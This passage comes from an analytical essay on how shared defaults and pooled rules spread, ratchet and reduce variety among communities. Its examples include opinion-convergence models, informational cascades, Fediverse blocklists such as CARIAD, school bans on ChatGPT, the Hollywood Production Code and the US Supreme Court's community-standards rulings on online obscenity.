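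The convergence theorem depends heavily on the model's assumption that two people influence each other in proportion to how far apart their values are. In reality, an illustrators' forum might pay no attention to an AI art forum. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and show that separate groups can survive if people ignore those whose values are too different from their own. In another simulation, each user periodically replaced their contacts with the ten people whose values were most similar to theirs, and the population split into distinct clusters.

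It also matters who is influential. If everyone has the same ideals and social ties work equally in both directions, the ties don't change the population's average values, just as anchoring doesn't move the mean when all communities anchor equally. But if a few people have far more influence than others and their values are outdated, they can hold back the whole population. A server that many others treat as a benchmark could hold back AI rules in the same way.

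Finally, the model assumes that each user's ideal is worth reaching. The researchers note that society can change for the worse, for example by eroding human rights protections, and that attachment to older values might then be useful. Similarly, a default that moves a forum toward a shared ban on sexual deepfakes takes away some of the forum's individuality but probably improves it.

### Copying that hides what communities know

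Communities may also follow a default because they think others know something they don't. Suppose forums decide one after another whether to adopt a tool for detecting AI-written text. Each forum runs a small test of whether the tool works well enough, and the test gives the right answer 75% of the time. Forums can see earlier forums' decisions but not their test results.

The first forum follows its own test. If the second forum's test supports the same decision, the second forum makes that decision too. Otherwise the evidence is evenly balanced, so it flips a coin. If both forums adopt the tool, the third should adopt it even if its own test suggests that the tool doesn't work, because the two earlier decisions are stronger evidence than one test. The third forum's decision then reveals nothing about its test, so the fourth forum and every later one are in the same position.

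*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls this an informational cascade. In this example, the forums eventually settle on the right decision about 81% of the time. A majority vote among 11 forums that revealed their test results would be right about 97% of the time. Ten thousand forums with the same rule may therefore provide less evidence than 11 that decided independently.

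A respected leader can make this worse. If the first forum's test is 76% accurate and everyone else's is 75% accurate, the second forum should copy the first, and so should everyone else. The forums are then right only 76% of the time. New server administrators who treat one large server as the benchmark could lose information this way, even if that server is slightly better informed than they are.

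Cascades are fragile, though, because little evidence supports them. A single published test, even one slightly less accurate than a forum's own, can make forums use their own evidence again. In the model with 75% accuracy, an average of ten public results per 1,000 decisions raises the chance of settling on the right choice from 81% to 98%. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a possible real example. In a New Mexico village, the share of farmers growing hybrid corn rose from zero to 60% in two years, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided it tasted worse.

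The laboratory evidence on information cascades is mixed. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid participants to guess which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. Each participant saw a private draw and heard the earlier guesses. When those guesses made it rational to ignore one's own draw, cascades usually formed. But in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005) repeated and extended the experiment with 227 people and found that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions.

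For AI norms, the theory applies best to factual questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as whether a detection tool works. It applies less well to whether a forum should welcome AI art, because another forum's decision may reflect only what its own members like. Many communities also copy rules to gain others' trust. New information about AI wouldn't necessarily change these communities' minds, because it might not affect whom others trust.

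### Enforcing a rule that most people dislike

To appear trustworthy, people may even enforce a rule they privately oppose. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five people firmly believed in a norm, and the other 995 opposed it with varying conviction. Sceptics complied if enough of their neighbours enforced the norm, and under slightly more pressure they started enforcing it too. The paper's explanation is that people who merely comply may look insincere, so they pressure others to prove their own sincerity.

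When the five believers were next to one another, the norm spread until nearly everyone complied with and enforced it. Two sceptics beside the believers gave in first, and their enforcement added to the pressure on the next sceptics. Eventually the believers could stop enforcing the norm because the sceptics were doing it. Adding an equal number of equally determined opponents didn't stop the norm from spreading.

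The norm failed to spread when the five believers were scattered at random. It also failed when everyone could see the whole population, unless about a third of the population were believers. Replacing more than 10% of the ties between neighbours with random ones stopped the spread too. In all these cases, sceptics could judge more accurately how unpopular the norm was.

The norm collapsed when the people enforcing it gradually came to believe in it. New believers no longer had to prove their sincerity, so they stopped pressuring others, and sceptics with stronger convictions began to disobey. In one typical run, two-thirds of the population eventually refused to comply.

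These results come from a simulation, and Centola and colleagues admit that it is nearly impossible to prove from real cases that a norm's supporters secretly oppose it. But they cite related evidence from a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, whose student members overestimated support for food rules that many broke in private. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports laboratory experiments in which people enforced judgements they didn't share about wines and an academic text. Duffy and Lafky (2021) found in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* that people could keep conforming to an old majority opinion after most of the group had privately come to prefer the alternative.

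An AI ban could work the same way. Suppose most members of a network of writers' forums use AI to check their grammar, but the shared default bans all AI assistance. A moderator who wants to relax the ban might enforce it strictly for fear of looking like a cheat. If the platform then counted how many forums enforced the ban, it would mistake this fear for support. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens with AI rules.

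### What keeps communities different

Lasting local reasons for a rule probably do the most to preserve variety among communities. An illustrators' forum has a reason to restrict AI images as long as its members lose work to them, even if the default is permissive, while a forum that merely copied the restriction has no such reason to keep it. Moderators can also write down why they chose a rule, so that their successors don't have to start from whatever they inherit.

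Ignoring distant defaults is less reliable. Suppose communities anchor to the mean with *a* = 0.2, but only if the default is within 5 points of their own setting. The community at 10 ignores the initial default of 4, while the other four move toward it. Because the platform still counts the community at 10, the default rises to 5.1 after five rounds. That is within 5 points of 10, so the last community starts to move too, and all five converge on about 5.1. Under the median, the default would have stayed at 3 and the community at 10 would have kept its setting.

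Separate defaults for different types of community can prevent this. For example, the communities at 1, 2, 3 and 4 could share a default of 2.5 while the community at 10 has its own. If every community then converged completely on its group's default, the average squared distance moved would be 1, compared with 10 for a single default at the mean of all five. The four similar communities would still lose their differences, and the platform would have to decide which communities belong together.

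Contact between communities can either preserve or reduce variety. In Centola and colleagues' simulation, wider contact protected people from an unpopular norm, while in the DeepMind model, stronger social influence made everyone alike. The results differ because sceptics in the simulation judged the norm's support from what they saw, while users in the DeepMind model moved toward the average. A platform could therefore show communities how many others chose each setting, instead of only the default.

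Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that people may make better decisions overall if early choices stay hidden until a whole group has chosen. A platform could ask the first 11 forums to test the detection tool independently, then publish all their decisions together. Those 11 would have to decide without help, but later forums would have much better evidence, because the majority of the 11 would be right 97% of the time.

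Publishing communities' choices won't help if most communities already enforce a rule they dislike, because the rule will look popular. Centola and colleagues point out that universal enforcement can be stable even if everyone can see everyone else and nobody believes in the norm. The platform would have to ask moderators and members privately what they want. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, participants publicly agreed with a group judgement they knew to be false, but stopped when they could answer anonymously.

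## One-way ratchets toward restriction and toward permissiveness

In the anchoring model, strict communities relax toward the shared default as readily as lenient ones tighten, but real strict communities may relax less readily. A forum that bans AI images during a wave of spam can easily keep the ban for years after the spam stops, because nobody has a pressing reason to reconsider it.

A ratchet is a process in which moves in one direction are easier to make, or harder to undo, than moves in the other, and in which each change starts from where the last one ended. Moves tend to cancel out if both directions are equally easy. If communities regularly choose again from scratch, a one-sided move disappears at the next choice.

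Rules can also get stricter without a ratchet. The difference shows when the reason for the stricter rule goes away.

| Process | Why forums tighten their rules on AI images | When they loosen them again |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Members come to dislike AI images | When members change their minds |
| Race | Each forum wants to attract illustrators from the others | When rival forums loosen theirs |
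| Justified tightening | Scammers use AI images to cheat members | When forums can stop the scams another way |
| Ratchet | Any of the reasons above | Late or never, although the reason has gone |

A rule can ratchet in one direction even when opinion and evidence don't shift overall. Suppose that each year two incidents each give a forum good reason to tighten its rule by one step, and two others each give it equally good reason to loosen the rule by one step. If the moderators tighten the rule both times but loosen it only once, it gets one step stricter every year.

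### When communities only tighten

Suppose the five communities with strictness levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 anchor to the mean but never loosen their rules. In each round, communities below the default move halfway toward it (*a* = 0.5), and communities above it stay where they are. The default starts at 4, so the settings become 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 10, and the mean rises to 4.6. The lenient communities then tighten further to follow the higher default. After *n* rounds, the default is 10 − 6 × 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 10, a complete ban. If the communities instead only loosen their rules, the default falls toward 1.

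| Round | Default if communities only tighten | Default if they move both ways | Default if they only loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Eventually | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Communities that only tighten end up at 10, just as they did when the strictest one alone refused to move.

A weaker ratchet moves the default less. If, in each round, communities below the default move 20% of the way toward it and those above it move only 5%, the default rises from 4 to 6.25 and stops there.

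Under the median, the default stays at 3 in all these cases. But the median only protects against outliers. If all five communities tighten their rules by one step after every scandal and never loosen them, the median also rises by one step each time.

A platform could remove the influence of past defaults by asking communities what they would choose if there were no default. If they still answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the mean would return to 4 immediately.

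### How the CARIAD blocklist works

The closest observed case is blocklist sharing in the Fediverse, where administrators have good reason to cut off harmful servers quickly. In *Fediverse Blocklists*, one administrator tells Gehl that trolls can buy a cheap domain name and have a server running 20 minutes later. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, describes new servers overwhelmed by hate speech, spam and illegal content.

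Shared blocklists let a new administrator block hundreds of servers at once. IFTAS reports that some software platforms now offer its lists as default options, so these lists are an example of many communities' bans becoming a default for others.

One of them, CARIAD, records which sites are blocked by a group of large, established Mastodon servers that together host about half of all Mastodon accounts. To become a source, a server must have run for at least six months, have blocks of its own and not appear on an IFTAS denylist. Every source counts equally, whatever its size. When at least 51% of the sources block a site, IFTAS staff review it before adding it. In July 2026, IFTAS began publishing separate lists for sites blocked by at least 51%, 66% or 80% of the sources.

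The threshold for including a block greatly affects the length of a pooled blocklist. According to IFTAS's policy, fewer than 10% of all the blocks it observed appeared on more than half of its sources' lists. A list of every block made by any of those servers would therefore be over ten times as long as a list of blocks made by a majority.

IFTAS warns in the policy that CARIAD's sources are mostly in North America, Western Europe and Southeast Asia, and it expects the list to favour the speech and prejudices of white people and the global north. It also says that the list does not protect LGBTQ people and other marginalised groups, who need additional lists. Majority agreement therefore makes the list too lenient for some communities, even if copying makes it too strict for others.

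### How copying can keep a site on the list

IFTAS also anticipates that its sources may copy the CARIAD list. If a source blocks a site because it is on the list, IFTAS counts that block as further support for the listing. IFTAS says in its policy that agreement on some sites may "slowly progress to 100%" and promises to monitor this.

Suppose CARIAD has ten sources and six of them block a site. The other four import the list, and later some of the original six change their minds.

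| What happens | Servers blocking the site | Servers that decided for themselves to block it | Lists that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six servers block the site | 6 of 10 | 6 | 51% |
| The other four import the 51% list | 10 of 10 | 6 | 51%, 66% and 80% |
| Four of the original six relent | 6 of 10 | 2 | 51% |
| A fifth relents | 5 of 10 | 1 | None |

It took six independent decisions to put the site on the list, but only two to keep it there. Copying also temporarily put the site on the 80% list, although only 60% of the servers had ever judged it for themselves. A stricter threshold is therefore less protective than it looks when the sources copy a list with a looser threshold.

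Low thresholds make the ratchet much stronger. Gehl describes one list that included any site that two administrators had blocked. If eight other sources copied such a list and both original administrators then lifted their blocks, the eight copies would keep the site listed indefinitely. Under a 51% threshold, copies alone can't keep a site listed as long as the sources that originally blocked it are free to lift their blocks, because those sources must have been a majority.

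Agreement among servers can also be less independent than it looks. The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023) points out that some servers share moderators or decide on blocks together. Administrators also announce blocks under the hashtag #FediBlock, and others may copy them without checking. In those cases, requiring several servers to agree adds little protection.

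The choice of sources can have a similar effect. An older version of *fediverse blocklists*, which documents the blocklists that the developer Seirdy maintains, requires every source to block at least half of a core list of especially harmful servers. This keeps out servers that hardly moderate. But if a source lifted enough of those blocks, it would no longer qualify, and its more lenient judgements would stop counting.

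There is little sign that copying was widespread in CARIAD when IFTAS wrote its policy. No site had been blocked by all the sources, and most blocks fell far short of majority support. But these figures cover only one point in time. To tell whether copying was increasing agreement, IFTAS would have to record which blocks each source had decided on for itself.

### Why removing a block is harder than adding one

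CARIAD automatically drops a site once too few sources block it. The owner of a listed site can also appeal for free, and IFTAS usually handles requests within three business days. The appeal must be in English and include evidence that the owner has resolved the problem, which is hard to provide if the site never had a problem.

Servers that use a shared blocklist may keep blocking a site after the list drops it. If an administrator imported the list as a file, the block stays until someone removes it. IFTAS intended a tool called FediCheck to pass removals on to subscribed servers, but has since discontinued it. Subscriptions through other software can still pass on removals, depending on the settings.

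GoToSocial's *Domain Permission Subscriptions* describes server software that checks every subscribed list once a day and adds any new blocks. The software lifts a block only if the site is no longer on any subscribed list and the administrator has turned on an option to remove such entries.

A single list is therefore enough to block a site, and the site stays blocked until it is off every list. Suppose a server subscribes to three lists that all include a site by mistake, and each list has a 50% chance of being corrected within a year. If the corrections are independent, the chance that all three are made within the year is only 12.5%.

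Merging lists can also make blocks harsher. FediBlockHole, a tool for combining blocklists, distinguishes between fully blocking a server and "silencing" it, which makes contact harder without ending it. If two lists give different severities for the same server, the tool follows the maximum rule by default and applies the harsher one. Administrators can set it to apply the milder one instead, require several lists to agree, or keep a list of servers the tool must never block.

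FediBlockHole makes one exception when members follow people on a server that is about to be fully blocked. By default, it silences the server first, so that those people have time to move elsewhere, and imposes the full block once nobody follows anyone there. This spares existing friendships, but it also means the full block takes effect when nobody on the blocking server has much reason to object.

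Some lists deliberately make removal rare. IFTAS publishes one for spam services and abandoned servers, and says it is "highly unlikely to ever retract an entry". This makes sense for a server that exists only to send spam. But IFTAS's new Omnibus file combines these entries with the 51% list and a list of high-risk sites, so an administrator who wants a single download gets some bans that are much less likely to be removed than others.

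A more basic problem, according to Gehl, is that a list doesn't include the reasons for its entries, so someone who imports it can't tell when those reasons no longer apply. Entries can then spread from one list to another. The Nexus of Privacy describes a widely used Twitter blocklist that began with an older list, whose curator had added many trans and Black users out of personal dislike.

Reasons are often missing from individual servers' blocklists too. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their blocklists, and only 169 of those gave reasons. The most common reason was spam, followed by harassment.

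### How moderators weigh the risks

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 11 Mastodon moderators and one experienced user about how they decide. Some preferred to block suspicious servers before anything went wrong. One participant argued that a mistaken block causes at most a temporary loss of communication, while failing to block a server could expose people to harassment. Another said waiting would only mean blocking the same servers a few months later, after many more complaints.

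This reasoning can be sound for each server and still produce a list with many mistakes. If harassment is 20 times as bad as losing contact with a harmless server, a moderator should block any server with more than a 1 in 21 chance of harassing members. Most of the borderline servers on the list would then be harmless. Someone who imports the list won't know which servers were blocked on a 5% suspicion rather than proof.

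Moderators also get less evidence after they block a server. Members report harassment from a bad server left unblocked, but nobody can report the conversations they would have had with a harmless server that was blocked. Members may complain if they lose contact with friends, but they are unlikely to miss people they never met.

Not all participants favoured blocking first. Some said they checked shared lists by hand because they didn't want to apply someone else's moral judgement to a whole community. One moderator kept private notes so that colleagues could review each block later. Another advised new moderators to start with strict rules and relax them later, and sometimes changed decisions when members objected.

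The interviews explain why a ratchet could develop, but twelve people are too few to establish how strong it is, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gehl measured how often moderators lift blocks. The creator of one list told Gehl that blocked administrators rarely try to make amends and often double down instead. If he is right, some blocks last because the behaviour that prompted them continues. Few removals would therefore be consistent with either a ratchet or a mostly correct list.

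### How permissive defaults become hard to tighten

The Fediverse also has a ratchet toward permissiveness, which mostly benefits its largest servers. Two of the moderators Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to block large servers such as mastodon.social because they thought its moderation was poor, but doing so would have cut their own members off from a huge number of people. The Nexus of Privacy reports that many people consider mastodon.social "too big to block", and that Mastodon strengthened its position in 2023 by signing up newcomers there by default.

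Each new friendship with someone on the large server makes that server harder to block later. A small server might easily have blocked mastodon.social when none of its members followed anyone there, but not once half of them did. In the meantime, mastodon.social's moderation could get worse without anyone acting on it. IFTAS notes that large servers have generally preferred preserving relationships to blocking, but hesitate less to block a small server with few accounts. The same network can therefore become too strict toward small servers and too lenient toward large ones.

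AI developers face comparable pressures when they decide what a chatbot should refuse. Users who dislike a refusal can switch to a competitor. If, to avoid losing users, each of five developers loosened its rules toward the industry average but never tightened them, the average would fall as it does in the loosen-only model, and the most permissive developer would determine where it settled.

People also come to depend on what a chatbot allows. A novelist who has written half a book with a chatbot that describes violence would lose more if the chatbot stopped than if it had never started. Existing users may therefore resist a stricter rule they would have accepted at the start.

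The benefits of refusing are often invisible. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100,000 questions about mixing household chemicals, and one answer would have led to a serious injury. The developer can count the complaints and cancelled subscriptions, but not the injury that didn't happen, so the developer's evidence favours loosening. The Fediverse moderator's evidence favours tightening instead, because the moderator hears about the harm that permission causes and rarely learns what people missed because of a block.

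Hidden refusals can keep an unnecessarily strict default in place. If a chatbot gives a vague answer instead of openly declining, the user may not realise that a rule is responsible, so fewer people complain. Open refusals make both needless restrictions and users' dissatisfaction easier to notice.

These pressures make a permissive ratchet plausible, but they don't prove that AI developers are in one. A developer that starts answering more medical questions may simply be correcting a default that was too cautious. It can also reverse the change for all its users with one update, whereas hundreds of servers may each have to remove a mistaken blocklist entry. If the change causes harm, a scandal can expose it and give the developer a strong reason to act.

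Testing for a ratchet would require following particular defaults over time. Suppose a developer allows realistic images of celebrities because its competitors do. If the competitors later forbid them and the developer does too, competition is enough to explain both changes. If the developer keeps allowing the images because existing users would leave if it stopped, the earlier loosening has made the default harder to tighten. Counting how many defaults became more permissive would not distinguish these two cases.

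### School bans that came and went

Restrictions on AI can be lifted as well as added, as American schools show. The country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, both banned ChatGPT soon after its release, dropped the bans, and then imposed new restrictions in 2026.

| Period | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | Blocks ChatGPT on school devices and networks | Bans ChatGPT |
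| Mid-2023 | Chancellor is ready to "embrace" its potential | Superintendent considers a more permissive policy |
| Before September 2026 | Draft policy leaves most student uses to teachers | Pupils aged 13 and over may use AI under supervision |
| September 2026 | Bans student use through 8th grade, with limited pilots in high schools | Suspends student use on district devices in all grades |

Los Angeles restricted AI tools in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. New York's chancellor had changed course by May 2023. Los Angeles later let pupils use AI tools after a lesson on "digital citizenship", according to LAist. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts most of these events.

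The districts lifted their first AI bans and later imposed new ones, which looks more like shifting opinion than a strong ratchet in either direction. A strong ratchet toward restriction would have kept the first bans in place, and a strong one toward permissiveness would have prevented the new bans, since by 2026 pupils and teachers had had three years to get used to AI.

New York's second change took less than six months. On 24 March, New York City Public Schools (2026) released draft AI guidance that used a traffic-light system and put almost all student use in the yellow category, where teachers would decide. After an intense backlash, the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said the draft had "missed the mark", and the district announced the much stricter policy.

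That policy covers nearly 600,000 pupils for the 2026–27 school year, according to the New York City Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five supervised pilots. The policy makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programmes such as computer science. It bans companion chatbots, which people use for emotional or social company, in every grade.

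The new bans are stricter than the old ones only in some respects. New York's first ban concerned one chatbot, while its second covers all software in which pupils use generative AI but exempts some pupils and allows pilots. The rules have ratcheted up if we count only the forbidden products, but someone looking at the exceptions might conclude the opposite.

Los Angeles announced its restrictions a few hours after New York, as Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported. Los Angeles may have copied New York, and the decision surprised even the chair of its AI committee. But the timing may instead be explained by the committee's first meeting, which K-12 Dive reported was held that day. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, traces both decisions to parents' concerns about technology in schools. Two districts responding to the same concerns could act at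 about the same time without either influencing the other.

The new bans may be harder to remove than the first ones, which depended on a few officials' judgement. Parents, teachers and students have since organised campaigns, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to oppose any attempt to loosen the rules. News From The States reported that about half the candidates for Chicago's school board signed a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium there.

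Both districts still plan to reconsider. New York's moratorium lasts one year, and a group that includes students, educators and parents will report on its effects and on the pilots. Los Angeles's committee is due to make recommendations by the end of the same school year. If the reviews find that some tools help pupils learn, the districts' response will be better evidence of whether a ratchet exists than the bans themselves. Lifting the restrictions on those tools would show that the districts can still loosen their rules when the evidence changes, whereas keeping them because no official wants to face the campaigners would show that the bans have become harder to undo than to impose.

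## What happened when film and internet companies merged local rules

New York and Los Angeles could each reverse their school AI policies without asking anyone else. A company that offers the same product everywhere has less freedom, because that product may have to satisfy many communities. Hollywood studios faced this problem a century ago, and web publishers, social media platforms and online game shops have faced it since.

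### From local film cuts to a national list

Chicago passed the first American film censorship ordinance in 1907, and four states set up censor boards between 1911 and 1916. The Supreme Court ruled state film censorship constitutional in 1915. Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, counts seven of the 48 states with boards after 1921. Many towns and cities also had censors, usually the police. Places with official censorship accounted for over 60% of the studios' domestic sales and almost all their foreign sales.

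The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *The Don'ts and Be Carefuls* (1927) condensed the restrictions and cuts of state and foreign censors into a single list of advice for producers. A committee chaired by the producer Irving Thalberg compiled it for the association, which represented the studios and was often called the Hays Office after its president, Will Hays. The 11 Don'ts, which films were never to show, included drug trafficking, childbirth and ridicule of the clergy. The 26 Be Carefuls included arson, hangings and surgical operations. Some of the combinations were odd, such as the bans on both wilful offence to any race and sexual relationships between black and white characters.

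The committee seems to have used its judgement instead of a fixed threshold, and studios could ignore the resulting list. Jason Joy, who administered it, persuaded producers mainly by pointing out how much they would save by not filming scenes they couldn't use.

Sound then made local cuts more damaging. Censors could remove a scene from a silent film and leave the rest intact, but cutting a sound film put the picture and dialogue out of step, according to Flinders University Library's history of the association. Producers therefore wanted firmer guidance before filming. They also wanted looser rules, because they thought dialogue could deal delicately with subjects that silent films had to avoid.

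The Production Code of 1930 gave studios firmer guidance by adding moral principles to the earlier prohibitions, including a rule against making audiences sympathise with crime or sin. Its drafters justified a single standard by arguing that films reached people of every age and class and were hard to confine to selected groups. But they also suggested, in the text reproduced in Digital History's *Film Censorship*, that special theatres for adults, which did not yet exist, could show films unsuitable for general audiences.

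### How strict the film standard became

The studios never obeyed every censor. *What shocked the censors!* (1933), a pamphlet listing cuts ordered by New York's board, warned that making every state board's cuts would often "leave almost nothing" of a film. This is what we would expect under the any-ban rule, but the pamphlet was campaign literature against censorship. It did not compare any film's cuts across states, so readers could not check the claim.

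The pamphlet is better evidence that the common standard was looser than New York wanted, since the state's censors were still cutting scenes three years after the studios adopted the Code. It also complains that some boards banned whole films that others licensed, and that producers kept the censors in mind even when making films for states without any. If producers did this, audiences in the 41 states with no state board were getting films partly shaped by censors in the other seven.

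Enforcement became much stricter in 1934. The association created the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, and films needed its seal of approval before release. A studio that disagreed with Breen could appeal only to the presidents of the member companies, as *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940) records.

Maltby illustrates the system with Breen's 1939 review of the script for the comedy *His Girl Friday*. Breen warned that British censors would reject any insane character, so the filmmakers agreed to play a condemned man as "a confused soul". He also advised them to film a "protection shot" for a gallows scene, so that places without the death penalty, which usually cut such scenes, could show a different version. Changing the condemned man only for Britain, however, would have meant filming much of the story twice, so everyone got the British version.

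British rules affected other American films too. Married couples slept in single beds on screen because the British Board of Film Censors required it. British censors always deleted the word "lousy", and Breen's office would not approve it for any film. For other words, the association only warned producers where censors would delete them. TIME reported that Hays's list marked "bum" and "punk" as deleted in England, and "stick 'em up" as deleted in the United States and Canada.

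Merging objections from many countries also had benefits. *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* reproduces a November 1939 list of terms for producers to omit, including ethnic slurs against Chinese, Italian, Mexican and Jewish people. A town with no Mexican residents might never have objected to a slur against Mexicans, but the studios wanted to sell films in Mexico. Pooling can protect a minority that has little influence locally but more elsewhere.

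Studios gained too, because they could settle most objections before filming instead of losing scenes afterwards. Writers learned to satisfy cautious and worldly audiences with the same line. Joy wanted conventions that would suggest things to "the sophisticated mind" but mean nothing to the inexperienced. In *His Girl Friday*, for example, a reporter says a man shot his psychiatrist "right in the classified ads".

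Communities could depart from the Code only by being stricter. State boards still existed and could cut a film that Breen had approved, but a city that wanted a franker version could not get one, because the studio had never filmed it.

The Code loosened slowly. The ban on interracial relationships lasted until December 1956, and the ban on any hint of "sex perversion", which included homosexuality, until October 1961. The association relaxed the rule on drugs in 1946, restored the complete ban in 1951 and relaxed it again in 1956. Meanwhile, television, foreign films, defiant directors and court rulings weakened the whole system. In 1968, the industry replaced the Code with age ratings, which let adults see films that were unsuitable for children. The Code's drafters had described a similar alternative in 1930.

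### Censor boards or Catholic campaigners?

One could also see the Code as the work of a single well-organised group, in which case pooling mattered much less. Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted a moral code for the studios in 1929, and the studios adopted it with some revisions the next year. In 1934, the Catholic Legion of Decency threatened to boycott films, and strict enforcement followed within months.

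Comparing the Code with the 1927 list suggests that both explanations are partly right. At least eight of the 11 Don'ts reappear in the Code that Breen enforced, including those on drugs, childbirth, venereal disease and interracial relationships. The trade association had compiled the Don'ts from censors' decisions before Lord and Quigley started work. The two men mainly added the moral reasoning that connected the prohibitions. For example, the 1927 list included a caution about sympathy for criminals, which the Code turned into a general principle about all wrongdoing.

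The boycott threat better explains why enforcement tightened in 1934, but Maltby disputes the familiar story of a sudden Catholic victory. He sees that year as the culmination of long negotiations and thinks films changed gradually. He also argues that the studios cared much more about keeping control of distribution than about censorship. They feared government antitrust action, and concessions on film content were a less risky way to satisfy their critics.

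The censors probably supplied most of the specific prohibitions, but the merged rules became binding only because a few large companies controlled distribution and had their own reasons to cooperate. AI developers have less need of a single version than the studios did, because they can often change a setting for one community without affecting the others, whereas a studio had to refilm the scene.

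### Local standards on a national internet

American obscenity law once protected local differences. Some early courts judged books by their effect on especially sensitive people, which gave those people something like a veto. In 1957, the Supreme Court replaced this test with one based on how an average person, applying community standards, would react. In 1973, it added that people in Maine or Mississippi did not have to accept what was tolerated in Las Vegas or New York.

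Local standards worked when publishers could choose where to send their books, but a website was available everywhere. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to display "patently offensive" sexual material online where under-18s could see it, and offensiveness depended on community standards. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that "the community most likely to be offended" would set the standard for everyone. The Court said a parent who emailed birth control information to their 17-year-old at college could go to prison if the college town found it offensive, even if nobody at home did.

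The Court struck down the law's restrictions on indecent material, partly for this reason and partly because they were vague and could cover serious discussions of safe sex or prison rape. Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA). It covered only commercial material on the web, exempted anything with serious value for minors, and let publishers comply by putting restricted material behind an age check. An appeals court still blocked it, because publishers would have to follow the standards of the "most puritan" community in the country.

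In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that relying on community standards did not by itself make the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) unconstitutional, though they disagreed on most other points.

| Justice | Whose standard should apply online? | Why COPA should survive this challenge, or not |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | That of every community the publisher reaches | It covers too little for local differences to matter much |
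| O'Connor | The nation's | The challengers hadn't shown large enough differences |
| Breyer | The nation's adults' | Congress meant a national standard, which avoids most of the problem |
| Kennedy | Left undecided | A lower court should first work out what the law covers |
| Stevens | Not that of the least tolerant community | It should not survive, because it restricts material that many communities accept |

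Thomas in effect accepted an any-ban rule. He argued that publishers who didn't want to follow the strictest community's standards could use a medium that let them choose their audience, as earlier cases had required of businesses using the post and telephone. Kennedy replied that this could shut people out of an entire medium. Someone might want to publish only for neighbours in an avant-garde district, but a reader in a conservative village could decide what was acceptable.

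Stevens thought that community standards had once protected speakers from the least tolerant people, but that the internet let those people use the standards to restrict what everyone could see. If only a handful of places made a web page criminal, the law would effectively keep it from all 176.5 million Americans then online.

O'Connor (2002) wanted a national standard instead, which would work more like an average than a maximum. She answered the objection that the country was too diverse to have one by pointing out that courts already asked juries to apply the standards of all of California, which includes both liberal Berkeley and conservative Bakersfield.

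A national standard might not remove the strictest community's influence, though. Jurors would still judge the nation partly by the people they knew, as O'Connor and Breyer both accepted. Kennedy noted that prosecutors might also be able to choose where to bring a case. If juries in 49 of 50 districts would find a web page acceptable by what they took to be the national standard, a prosecutor could still bring the case in the fiftieth, which would restore the any-ban rule.

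### How much did communities really differ?

To settle the legal argument, the justices needed to know how much American communities' standards differed, but nobody had properly investigated this. The answer mattered because a rule that bans whatever any one community bans restricts much more when communities object to different things than when their objections overlap.

In its *Ashcroft v. ACLU* brief, the Department of Justice argued that American adults had "reasonably constant" views on what was suitable for minors. Justice Thomas pointed out that the challengers had produced no exhibit whose legality would depend on which community judged it. Justice O'Connor found their examples weak because, although communities disagreed about sex education and adoption by same-sex couples, the Child Online Protection Act was unlikely to cover material about either.

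Stevens cited studies showing that communities differed widely in their attitudes to works about homosexuality, masturbation and nudity. He acknowledged that COPA might exempt most of these works because they had serious value. But he saw no reason to expect communities that disagreed about serious works on these themes to agree about works without serious value.

Kennedy thought both sides were guessing, and that the important question was "community standards as to what?" Communities might disagree to very different degrees about hardcore pornography and a nude painting. His approach seems the most sensible, since subreddits also agree about some kinds of content and not others. Disagreement has to be measured separately for each kind of rule. For COPA, researchers could have shown the same images to mock juries in different parts of the country.

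The government also had a good argument that a strict common rule would be a small burden. COPA didn't require publishers to delete anything. Many states already made shops keep pornographic magazines behind a cover, and an age check would do the same online. Adults could buy an identification number for $16.95 a year, and about three million people had one. But the trial court found that age checks might deter adults from visiting a site, which could make the material harder to finance.

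The courts eventually stopped the law for other reasons. The Supreme Court blocked its enforcement in 2004, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union (2002, 2004)*. The majority thought filtering software might protect children with less effect on adults. A family could set a strict filter without imposing it on anyone else. Websites can also estimate a visitor's location much more easily now than in 2002, so they can often apply each place's rules only to visitors from that place.

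### Shared databases of terrorist content

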